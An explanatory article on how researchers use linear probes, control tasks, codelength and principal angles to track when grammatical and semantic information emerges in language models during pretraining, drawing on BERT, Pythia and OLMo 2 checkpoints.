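# How linguistic subspaces emerge, shift and interact during language-model pretraining

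## Language models, checkpoints and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of missing or upcoming words in a very large corpus. Although nobody supplies a grammar or a dictionary, the vectors inside the network come to carry information about grammar and meaning. A very simple classifier can identify from a word's vector whether the word is a noun or part of a person's name. To learn when in pretraining each kind of information becomes readable in this way, and what happens to it afterwards, researchers need copies of the model from many moments of training and a way to test what the vectors in each copy contain.

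### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model looks up a starting vector for each token (layer 0) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so each vector gradually comes to reflect the token's context. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

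In the sentence "They saw the saw", the word "saw" is first a verb and then a noun. At layer 0 both occurrences have the same vector, apart from any encoding of their position. A few layers up in a trained model, the two vectors differ because the layers have mixed in information from "They" for the verb and from "the" for the noun. A classifier can detect this kind of difference.

Hidden states vary a lot in size across models. BERT-Base, the Google model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of models ranging from 6 layers with hidden states of 512 numbers to 36 layers with hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

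The models also differ in what they practise on. BERT learns by masked-token prediction: training hides some tokens, and the model has to fill them in from the text on both sides. In the BERT runs of Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, the procedure masked or replaced 15% of the tokens, with a cap of 80 per sequence. Their corpus held 5.7 billion tokens, of which about 801 million served as targets. (BERT has a second, smaller objective as well, which is to judge whether one sentence really followed another in the source text.)

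Pythia and most recent models instead learn by next-token prediction, predicting each token from the ones before it. The targets are the input shifted by one place. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pythia's training sequences are therefore 2,049 tokens long, to yield 2,048 inputs and 2,048 targets.

The information that can be read from a word's hidden state depends on whether the model can use later words. In "The old man the boats", the word "man" is a verb, but only the words after it show this. A masked model can use "the boats" when it computes the hidden state for "man". A next-token model computes that state from only "The old man", however long it is trained.

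Most of what researchers know about grammar inside transformers (the type of network all these models use) comes from masked models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge and found that BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Only 13% of the studies compared masked and next-token models.

### A linear probe on one sentence

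A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model frozen. Suppose the probe's task is to name parts of speech. The researcher runs "They saw the saw" through the model and collects four hidden states, one per word. An annotator has already tagged the words as pronoun, verb, determiner and noun.

A linear probe is a matrix, θ, with one row for each number in the hidden state and one column for each class. For BERT-Base and four classes, θ has 768 rows and 4 columns. To label a word, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in a column and adds up the products. Repeating this for every column gives four scores, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts θ over thousands of annotated sentences so that the correct classes score higher. The researcher then tests the probe on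 sentences not used in training.

Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 768, and there were only two classes, verb and noun. The first "saw" is (2, 1, 5) and the second is (−1, 2, 5). Suppose also that training has produced (1, 0, 0) for the verb column and (0, 1, 0) for the noun column. The first "saw" scores 2 as a verb and 1 as a noun, so the probe labels it a verb. The second scores −1 as a verb and 2 as a noun, so the probe labels it a noun.

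Changing the third number in either vector from 5 to 500 would not change the scores. That number could encode the topic of the document or the length of the sentence, and this probe would not detect it. The scores depend only on the hidden state's projection onto the plane spanned by the probe's two columns.

The same holds in 768 dimensions, where the columns rarely line up with single coordinates. Any hidden state splits into a part within the span of the columns and a part at right angles to all of them, and the second part adds zero to every score. The span of the columns is the *task subspace*, the set of directions that the probe uses to predict the labels. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues base their method on treating the probe's matrix, and not only its score, as a result worth studying. For a probe that predicts 51 part-of-speech tags, the task subspace has at most 51 of BERT's 768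 dimensions. Because the predicted label depends only on the differences between scores, a choice between two labels, such as positive and negative sentiment, depends on a single direction.

There is one complication, which is that a model has many layers and the researcher may not know which one to probe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues let the probe decide. It receives the hidden states of a token from all layers, including layer 0, and forms a weighted average

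h′ = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + α₁₂h₁₂

before it applies θ. Training sets the weights α and the matrix θ together. The weights then give a rough indication of the depth at which the useful information sits.

The main reason to use a linear probe rather than a small neural network is that two flat subspaces have well-defined angles between them, while the curved regions that a non-linear probe would identify are much harder to compare. A small neural network might recover more, though, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores non-linearly. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their harder tasks, and their probe stayed mostly around chance on question answering.

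A successful probe shows that the labels can be recovered from the hidden states, but as Graichen and colleagues point out, the model may not use the directions the probe finds when it makes its own predictions.

### The recurring tasks

The studies share a few labelling tasks. The examples below are illustrations, and the label sets are the ones Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used.

| Task | Example | Labels |
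|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | In "They saw the saw", the last word is a noun | 51 tags |
| Dependency relations | In "The dog chased the cat", "cat" is the object of "chased" | 36 relations |
| Named entities | In "Marie Curie moved to Paris", "Marie Curie" is a person | 18 entity types |
| Coreference | In "Anna said she was late", "Anna" and "she" are the same person | in or out of a coreferring mention |
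| Semantic tags | "No" and "every" are both determiners, but one negates and the other quantifies | 69 tags |
| Topic | A post about a goalkeeper's save record belongs to the hockey list | 20 mailing lists |
| Sentiment | "A dull, lifeless film" is negative | positive or negative |
| Inference | "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is playing football" | entailment, contradiction or neutral |

Some of these tasks test less than their names suggest, because the probe has to output one label per token. In the dependency task, the probe labels a word's relation to its head (the word it depends on) but doesn't have to identify the head. In the coreference task, it marks the tokens that corefer with something else in the sentence, without matching them to each other. A probe can therefore score well on these tasks without fully parsing a sentence or resolving its pronouns.

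Topic, sentiment and inference pose the opposite problem, because each label applies to a whole text. The researchers copy the label onto every token, so even the "A" in "A dull, lifeless film" counts as negative. In BERT, this is a fair test of whether sentiment has spread through the sentence. In a next-token model, the opening "A" cannot reflect the words that follow, so some tokens have labels that cannot be determined from the text up to that point. Van der Wal and colleagues, who applied the method to next-token models, kept sentiment and topic but left out inference.

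### Checkpoints and the public suites

A step is one update of the model's weights on one batch of text, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a given step. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) observe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that most developers who publish a model release only the final checkpoint. Studies of training therefore rely on a few model suites released with intermediate checkpoints.

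Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, retrained BERT-Base 25 times with different seeds, the numbers that fix each run's initial weights and the order of its training data. They released intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs. Pythia covers a wide range of model sizes but has only one run for each size and version of the data. Its models all train on the same data in the same order, which makes them easy to compare. PolyPythias adds nine seeds for the smaller models. For the 160-million-parameter model, it also includes runs that vary only the data or only the initial weights. The OLMo 2 family, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the largest and most recent of the four.

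| Suite | Objective | Sizes (parameters) | Seeds per size | Checkpoints | Earliest saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | masked token | one (BERT-Base) | 25, of which 5 have intermediate checkpoints | 28 for each of the 5, plus the untrained model | step 0, then 20,000 |
| Pythia | next token | eight, 70 million to 12 billion | 1 | 154 per model | step 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512 |
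| PolyPythias | next token | five, 14 million to 410 million | 10 | 154 per run | as Pythia |
| OLMo 2 | next token | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 1 | thousands across the family | step 0 (1 billion); step 150 or earlier (7 billion) |

The last column matters because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that many tasks in the MultiBERTs had nearly reached their final level by step 20,000, the first trained checkpoint. To capture earlier learning, they trained the five models again from the same initial weights, saving 29 more checkpoints per seed from step 10 onwards. The original training text was not public, so they assembled a close substitute. Their BERT trajectories therefore join, at step 20,000, two sets of runs that share initial weights but were trained on slightly different data.

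OLMo 2 has a similar gap. Some checkpoints are missing, although according to Ai2's code repository they are available at least every 1,000 steps. Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran a rough script over the 7-billion-parameter model and found checkpoints at a few irregular early steps (150, 600 and 700), with several later ones missing. The 1-billion-parameter model is the smallest in the family, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. Its early checkpoints come from a separate release, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun that starts from the official step 0 and saves every 1,000 steps up to 37,000. The rerun does not reproduce the official model exactly. The two releases share only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so studying the first 10,000 steps in detail requires the rerun.

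Step numbers are also not directly comparable between suites, because a step can cover very different amounts of text. Biderman and colleagues used batches of about 2.1 million tokens for every Pythia model, so 10,000 steps cover 21 billion tokens. That is over 150 times the 133 million tokens that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues give for the first 10,000 steps of BERT training. The batch sizes that Walsh and colleagues list for OLMo 2 work out to about 4.2 million tokens a step for the 7-billion model and twice that for the two larger ones.

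To follow a task through training, researchers train a new probe at every checkpoint. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained 2,610 probes, one for each combination of 58 checkpoints, five seeds and nine tasks (the eight above plus question answering). Each probe yields a score and a subspace, and researchers can use the whole series to ask three questions.

- When does a subspace emerge? That is, from which step can a probe recover the labels clearly better than it can from the untrained network?
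- How does it shift? The directions that identify nouns at step 10,000 may not be the ones that identify them at step 100,000, and they may sit in different layers.
- How does it relate to the subspaces of other tasks? Part of speech and dependency relations might share many directions or few, and the overlap might grow or shrink as training continues.

The first of these is harder than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as "clearly better", and probes can score surprisingly well even on an untrained network.

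## What a probe score measures, and how a date is read from it

When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed BERT at step 0, before it had processed any text, their probes scored above 60% F1 on part of speech and on coreference. (F1 runs from 0 to 100% and drops when a probe applies a label to the wrong tokens or misses tokens that should have it. The researchers averaged it across labels, so rare labels counted as much as common ones.) The weights at step 0 are random, so a good part of a probe's score can come from something other than what the model has learned.

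The probe is probably memorising words. An untrained network gives each word a random starting vector, but that vector is the same in every sentence. The probe is trained on thousands of sentences in which the vector for "the" is labelled "determiner", so it can learn that pairing even though the network has learned nothing. Determiners, pronouns and prepositions are small classes, so a few dozen pairings cover most of them. Memorisation fails on a word like "saw", whose label depends on the context, but most words in running text have one usual label.

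In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this explanation to build a baseline. They followed RoBERTa, a masked model closely related to BERT, through a million steps of pretraining. For comparison, they also trained a linear classifier on random vectors, one for each word type (a distinct word, as opposed to one occurrence of it), with no language model involved.

How easily a probe can memorise words changes during training, because the network changes how easily a word's identity can be recovered from its hidden states. Subtracting the step-0 score from every later score is therefore an unreliable correction for memorisation. Two better corrections are to measure memorisation separately at each checkpoint and to penalise the probe for memorising.

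### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it can solve only by memorising. For part of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every word type in the annotated corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type from the 45 tags of the real task, keeping the tags about as frequent as they really are.
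3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word gets the tag drawn for that word.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these tags, and test it on new sentences.

In "They saw the saw", both occurrences of "saw" might now be tagged as adverbs and "they" as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and output the tag it learned for that word. It can do this only for words that occurred in its training sentences, and its predictions for other words are guesses.

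Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a recurrent language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two contextual layers above it. They compared the two contextual layers with untrained recurrent layers placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives their part-of-speech results in percent. The control scores in the last two rows were calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real task.

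| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so almost all of its extra power went into memorising. It also tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", an error that the linear probe mostly avoided. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network picked up the plural ending and the proper-noun status separately and combined them, which would mean that the probe made the distinction itself.

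This is another reason to prefer linear probes, which also let us measure the angles between subspaces. But a linear probe that scores 71.2% on random tags is still memorising a great deal. When Hewitt and Liang restricted its matrix to rank 10, so it could use only ten directions, its score on random tags dropped to 64.0% while its score on real tags stayed at 97.0%. Ten directions are therefore nearly enough to separate 45 tags, and a full-size probe may include many directions that mostly help it recognise words.

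The untrained layers come within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer in part-of-speech accuracy, so judged on accuracy alone, training made almost no difference. But they differ by 10.8 points in selectivity, because word identity is much easier to recover from the untrained layers.

Selectivity can rise during training even if the part-of-speech score does not. Between ELMo's first and second layers, accuracy on real tags falls by 0.6 points, but selectivity rises by 5.4 because the control score falls by more. The same could happen between two checkpoints if word identity becomes harder to read from the network. Anyone dating the emergence of a subspace from selectivity should also look at the real and control scores separately.

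Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control version of tagging is too unlike the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so a pure lookup table is the best possible solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe, since hidden states carry word identity, which is what the control task requires.

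Low selectivity is therefore hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it to mean that researchers can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features. Low selectivity doesn't show that the linguistic information is missing.

The researcher also has to assign the random labels by the feature that the probe might use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a model's written reasoning, where a state's position alone provides part of the answer, so its control task assigns one random label to each position instead of each word.

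*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to follow 12 tasks through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the tagging tasks, the training and test sentences share words, so the control probe can score well by memorising each word's label. In the tasks where the probe predicts how common a word or sequence of words is, no test item occurs in the training set, so memorising does not help. Subtracting the control score therefore makes a large correction in the tagging tasks but only a small one in the frequency tasks.

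### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also accounts for how much the probe has to memorise. They imagine that two people, Alice and Bob, both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

If there are K classes and Alice ignores the hidden states, she needs log₂K bits to send each label, or n·log₂K bits for n labels. This is called a uniform code. With a probe, she can use fewer bits. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂p bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Alice therefore sends very few bits when the probe is confident and correct, but many when it is confident and wrong.

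Bob needs the probe too, however, so Alice has to pay for sending it. A probe that has found a simple rule is short to describe. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary pairings is long. The total number of bits is the codelength, and in the version that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use it is

L = −E[ Σ log₂ p(y | x, θ) ] + KL(β ‖ γ)

In the first term, x is the hidden state of a token, y is its correct label, and the sum runs over all annotated tokens. Training finds a distribution β over the matrix θ, called the posterior, rather than a single fixed matrix. β gives every weight a mean and a variance, and E is the average over matrices drawn from β. The first term is therefore the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels.

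The second term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior γ, a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on before seeing any labels. The more precisely the task requires a weight to be specified, the more bits that weight takes. Suppose, as a simplification, that the prior treats 16 values of a weight as equally likely. If the probe works with only one of them, specifying that value takes log₂16 = 4 bits. If any of four values would work equally well, it takes log₂(16/4) = 2 bits, and if all 16 would, it takes none.

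The prior is also sparsity-inducing, meaning it favours weights at or near zero. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attach a learned scale to each of the 768 numbers in BERT's hidden state. When training shrinks a scale towards zero, the probe stops using that number for every class at once. Training minimises both terms together, so a weight stays away from zero only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to send.

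In a hypothetical example, a corpus has 10,000 tokens and 17 part-of-speech tags, so the uniform code is 10,000 × log₂17 ≈ 40,875 bits long.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Cost of labels | Cost of probe | Codelength | Ratio to step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, step 0 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 1.00 |
| Trained, step 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 7,200 | 0.30 |
| Trained, step 100,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.25 |

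At step 0 a label takes 1.6 bits on average, well below the 4.09 bits of the uniform code. Memorising word types already shortens the code, even with the 8,000 bits for the probe included. At step 10,000 each label takes 0.4 bits on average, and the probe takes less than half as many bits as before. The *codelength ratio* is 7,200/24,000 = 0.30. Between the last two checkpoints the probe gets no better at predicting labels, so an accuracy curve would probably look flat. The ratio still drops because a simpler probe now predicts the labels equally well.

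Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saw this pattern in BERT. The F1 score for part of speech had levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but the codelength kept shrinking.

Voita and Titov found evidence that codelength separates learned structure from memorisation when they repeated Hewitt and Liang's ELMo experiments with the neural-network probe. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy wrongly ranks the random tags as better encoded. Codelength gives the correct order, with 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. Training also pruned the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight and codelength in none.

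They also compared trained with untrained contextual layers. On part of speech, the first layer of trained ELMo reached 97.8% accuracy and its random counterpart 95.7%. That gap is small, but sending the labels took 209,000 bits with the trained layer and 273,000 with the random one, about 31% more. As in Hewitt and Liang's comparison, even the random layer was built on trained word vectors, which BERT at step 0 does not have.

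Voita and Titov also compute codelength with an online code, which doesn't require Alice to send the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels with the uniform code. She and Bob then train the same probe on that portion, use it to encode the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the probe picks up a regularity after a few examples, all the later portions take few bits to send. For the real tags on the word vectors, the online code took 173,000 bits, close to the 163,000 from the variational version, and the two versions agreed on trends elsewhere too. The online code is easier to implement because it works with an ordinary probe.

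Codelength ratios are safer for following one task through training than for comparing tasks. A ratio of 0.30 on two tasks wouldn't mean that the model had learned equal amounts about both. Each ratio depends on how well the untrained network did on that task, and a task that is easy to memorise has less room to improve. The ratio also depends on the amount of annotation. The number of bits needed to encode the labels grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the number needed to encode the probe should grow much more slowly, so the probe's share of the total differs from task to task. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had about 7,700 training sentences for semantic tags and 550,000 sentence pairs for inference.

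### Shortcuts other than word identity

A probe can exploit superficial properties other than word identity. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined the structural probe. It learns a linear map under which the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between the words in the sentence's syntax tree. They trained it, along with an extension that also captures the type and direction of each link, on layer 16 of three finished models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large). They then checked which links it recovered.

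The probes did well on neighbouring words and much worse on distant ones. To isolate the effect of distance, the researchers generated simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth in the tree also mattered, and for the most deeply nested links in natural text, the trained probe did about as well as raw hidden states with no probe. The predictability of the words made little difference.

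Neither remedy removes this bias. A control task randomises labels by word type, but the distance between two words isn't a property of either type. A probe that used the shortcut would even score better on codelength, since "link each word to its neighbour" is a very short rule. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes recovered syntactic links far more accurately overall than their baselines, so distance can't be the whole explanation. But a syntax curve averaged over all links may level off when the short links have become readable and the long ones haven't. Their models were fully trained, and it remains open whether probes on early checkpoints rely more on distance.

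A probe from Wang and colleagues predicts, from the text before a verb, whether the verb will be singular or plural. In the test sentences, nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb. A baseline that used only the last token before the verb got 84.7% right, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer, presumably because a plural noun in that position is itself a hint that the subject is singular. The probe on Pythia-410M rose to 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, so only the eight points or so above the baseline require information from earlier in the text.

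### From a curve to a date

To say that part of speech "emerges at step 4,000", a researcher who has plotted a measure for every checkpoint still needs a rule that picks one point on the curve. The curve also has to rise, which raw accuracy doesn't guarantee. In 2019, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez reported nearly flat probe curves for a recurrent network. The studies use different rules for picking the point, and the resulting dates can differ by a factor of ten. The following curve is invented.

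| Step | Score | Share of total gain | Rise since last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0% | |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 7% | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.69 | 30% | 0.07 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 60% | 0.09 |
| 8,000 | 0.81 | 70% | 0.03 |
| 16,000 | 0.85 | 83% | 0.04 |
| 32,000 | 0.87 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 64,000 | 0.89 | 97% | 0.02 |
| 128,000 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.01 |

**Percentage of the maximum.** Liu and colleagues record the number of steps a model needs to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of its best score. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues mark the regions within 90% and 95% of the maximum on their plots. On the invented curve, 90% of the maximum is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which the model reaches at step 8,000.

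**Percentage of the gain.** This rule measures only the increase over the untrained score. The total gain is 0.30, and 90% of it brings the score to 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, which the model reaches at step 32,000. That is four times as late as step 8,000, where the score passed 90% of the maximum but the model had made only 70% of its gain.

The size of the discrepancy depends on the untrained score, s. If the maximum score is M, a model that reaches 90% of it has made (0.9M − s)/(M − s) of its gain. For M = 0.90, this is 89% when s is 0.10, 70% when s is 0.60, and zero when s is 0.81. The percentage-of-maximum rule therefore gives an early date to a task that is easy to memorise, regardless of what the model learns. Part of speech and coreference have high scores at step 0, so any claim that they are learned before another task should also be checked against the gain.

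The two rules are easy to mix up. Liu and colleagues define their measure as a share of the maximum, but they describe their main linguistic result as 97% of the "improvement" occurring within the first 20% of training. The mix-up matters little at 97%, since on the invented curve 97% of the maximum corresponds to 91% of the gain. But the share-of-maximum rule fails badly on another of their tasks, in which the model chooses between "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" to complete sentences such as "A chicken … has horns". RoBERTa scored best on this task at initialisation and mostly got worse from there, so the rule would date the ability to step 0, although the model never acquired it.

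Both percentages also depend on when training stops. If the invented run had ended at step 16,000 with a score of 0.85, 90% of the maximum would be 0.765, and the date would move from step 8,000 to step 4,000 even though the early part of the curve would be the same.

**Steepest rise.** Wang and colleagues look for the interval between two checkpoints in which the score rises fastest relative to the logarithm of the step. For neighbouring checkpoints at steps a and b, they compute

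(score at b − score at a) / (log b − log a)

and take the interval with the largest value. The date is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(a·b). In the invented curve, every interval from step 1,000 onwards is a doubling, so the denominators are equal and the largest rise wins. It is the 0.09 between steps 2,000 and 4,000, which gives a date of √(2,000 × 4,000), or about 2,800.

The date depends on measuring the rise against the logarithm of the step number. Per ordinary step, the score rises faster between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (0.07 over 1,000 steps) than between steps 2,000 and 4,000 (0.09 over 2,000 steps), so the date would move earlier, to about 1,400. Using ordinary steps favours the beginning of training because the later intervals are so long.

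The steepest rise has the advantage of not depending on the untrained score, and late improvements can't move it unless they are steeper still. But it dates the moment of fastest change, when the job may be only half done. It also forces a single date on curves that rise twice. For a task that predicts how common a word is, Wang and colleagues found the steepest rise in Pythia-1B between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 layers they could date, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. Their date for the whole model is a weighted average over layers, and it lands between the two, where hardly any layer was changing fastest. (They had a similar experience with Concept Energy, their measure based on the training loss: when they redefined its key event, its order relative to the probe dates changed for several tasks.)

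The same invented run therefore acquires its information at step 2,800, 8,000 or 32,000, depending on the rule. All three dates are valid, but a date is meaningless without its rule, and two tasks can be compared only under the same rule. The same procedures work for codelength ratios, with falls instead of rises. The ratio is 1 at step 0 by definition, so it always shows change relative to the untrained baseline.

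### Checkpoint spacing

If a score rises between two checkpoints, no rule can recover when in that interval it rose. In BERT, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found the steepest increase in F1 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 (the *steep phase*). There are no official MultiBERTs checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000. A researcher with only the official checkpoints would see a low score at step 0 and a score close to its final level at step 20,000, and could conclude only that the rise happened between them.

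The loss is worse when the question is about order. Suppose the score on one task rises at step 1,500 and the score on another at step 9,000. If the first trained checkpoint is at step 20,000, both scores may already be above 90% of their maximum there, and the two tasks would receive the same date. The steepest-rise rule can't separate them either, because it uses the logarithm of the step, which is undefined at step 0, so the interval from step 0 to step 20,000 is left out.

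The reruns by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fill this gap with a checkpoint at step 10, then one every 100 steps up to 1,000 and one every 1,000 steps up to 20,000. They continued the runs to step 40,000 to compare them with the official ones, and the scores agreed well. Liu and colleagues saved RoBERTa every 20,000 steps but more often during the first 12,800, for about 62 checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, roughly doubling up to 128,000, plus the last one at 143,000.

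Spacing checkpoints by doublings gives dates the same relative precision throughout training. A rise between steps 512 and 1,000 is dated to about step 716, but it could have happened anywhere in that interval, so the date may be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction. Wang and colleagues therefore treat two events as simultaneous if their dates differ by less than that factor. Their final interval, from step 128,000 to 143,000, is an exception because it spans only about a sixth of a doubling. Random variation in the score there affects the slope about six times as much as it would elsewhere, so a steepest rise in that interval would be somewhat suspect.

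### Converting steps to tokens

The number of tokens per step varies between runs, so comparing dates requires converting them to tokens first. Liu and colleagues trained with batches of 256 sequences, while the original RoBERTa recipe they were reproducing used 2,048, so step 10,000 in their run corresponds to about step 1,250 in the original. One pass through their 46-billion-token corpus took 360,851 steps, or about 127,000 tokens per step.

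The steep phase in BERT ended after 133 million tokens. Other runs reach that amount of text at very different steps.

| Run | Tokens per step | Step at which it has processed 133 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13,300 | 10,000 |
| RoBERTa | 127,000 | about 1,050 |
| Pythia | 2.1 million | about 63 |

The conversion can reverse an order. Wang and colleagues date the steepest rise of their singular-or-plural probe in Pythia-410M to step 297. Going by steps, this is before the steep phase in BERT has even begun. In tokens it is about 620 million, more than four times as much text as BERT had processed by the time its steep phase was over. (The tasks and the models differ, so this says nothing about which kind of model learns faster.)

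Tokens are an imperfect unit too. BERT predicts only about 14% of its tokens and Pythia nearly all of them, so the same amount of text gives BERT far fewer predictions to learn from. The number of updates also matters, because a network can change only a limited amount in 63 steps. In the BERT runs, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose gradually over the first 10,000 steps. The steep phase falls entirely within this warm-up, and a shorter warm-up might well have moved it, whether measured in steps or tokens.

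## Measuring how far one subspace lies from another

Two probes from different checkpoints can have the same score, and even the same codelength, while using different directions in the hidden state. To find out whether a subspace has moved, or how much two tasks' subspaces overlap, researchers have to compare the probe matrices directly.

A useful measure of the distance between two subspaces should depend only on the span of each matrix's columns, because many different matrices describe the same subspace. For example, if a researcher doubles every number in a probe's matrix, all the scores double and the highest score stays the highest, but the columns still point in the same directions. Subtracting one matrix from the other would give a large difference even though the subspace has not changed.

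### Principal angles

Two lines through the origin form a single angle, but two planes or two 51-dimensional subspaces form several, called principal angles. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) give the standard definition in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one possible when the new direction in each subspace must be perpendicular to all those already chosen there. This continues until the smaller subspace runs out of dimensions, so subspaces of dimensions p and q, with p ≤ q, have p principal angles.

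There is no need to search for these directions one by one. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compute all the angles between two probe matrices at once:

1. Replace the columns of each matrix with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that have the same span. This is called orthonormalising, and it produces two new matrices, Q_A and Q_B.
2. Multiply the transpose of the first by the second, M = Q_AᵀQ_B. Each entry of M is the cosine of the angle between one vector from Q_A and one from Q_B.
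3. Find the singular values of M. Singular value decomposition rotates the two bases until every vector in one overlaps with at most one vector in the other. The singular values are the overlaps that remain, and here they all lie between 0 and 1.
4. Take the arccosine of each singular value. The results are the principal angles, from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other subspace.

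Suppose each hidden state has three numbers. Probe A has the columns (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and probe B has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 4). A's columns span the horizontal plane. B's columns span a tilted plane, and both planes contain the first axis.

For A, we scale the first column down to unit length, which gives (1, 0, 0), and subtract the second column's overlap with it, which leaves (0, 1, 0). B's columns are already perpendicular, but the second has length 5, so we divide it by 5 to get (0, 0.6, 0.8). The rows of M are then (1, 0) and (0, 0.6), and its singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0° and 53.1°. The 0° angle comes from the axis that the planes share, and 53.1° is the tilt between them.

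The third step is needed even though M is already diagonal in this example, because step 1 could have returned a different basis for A's plane, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), each divided by √2. The entries of M would then be 0.71, 0.42, 0.71 and −0.42. None of these is 1, although the planes still share an axis, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.6.

Rescaling a probe doesn't change its subspace either. If we multiply A by 10, its columns become (20, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0), and orthonormalising them gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) again. Stretching only one column, or replacing a column with the sum of both, also leaves the subspace unchanged.

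The drawback is that every direction counts equally, even if the probe barely uses it. Hewitt and Liang's ten-direction probe suggests that most directions in a full-size part-of-speech probe may contribute little to its predictions, but they still account for most of the angles.

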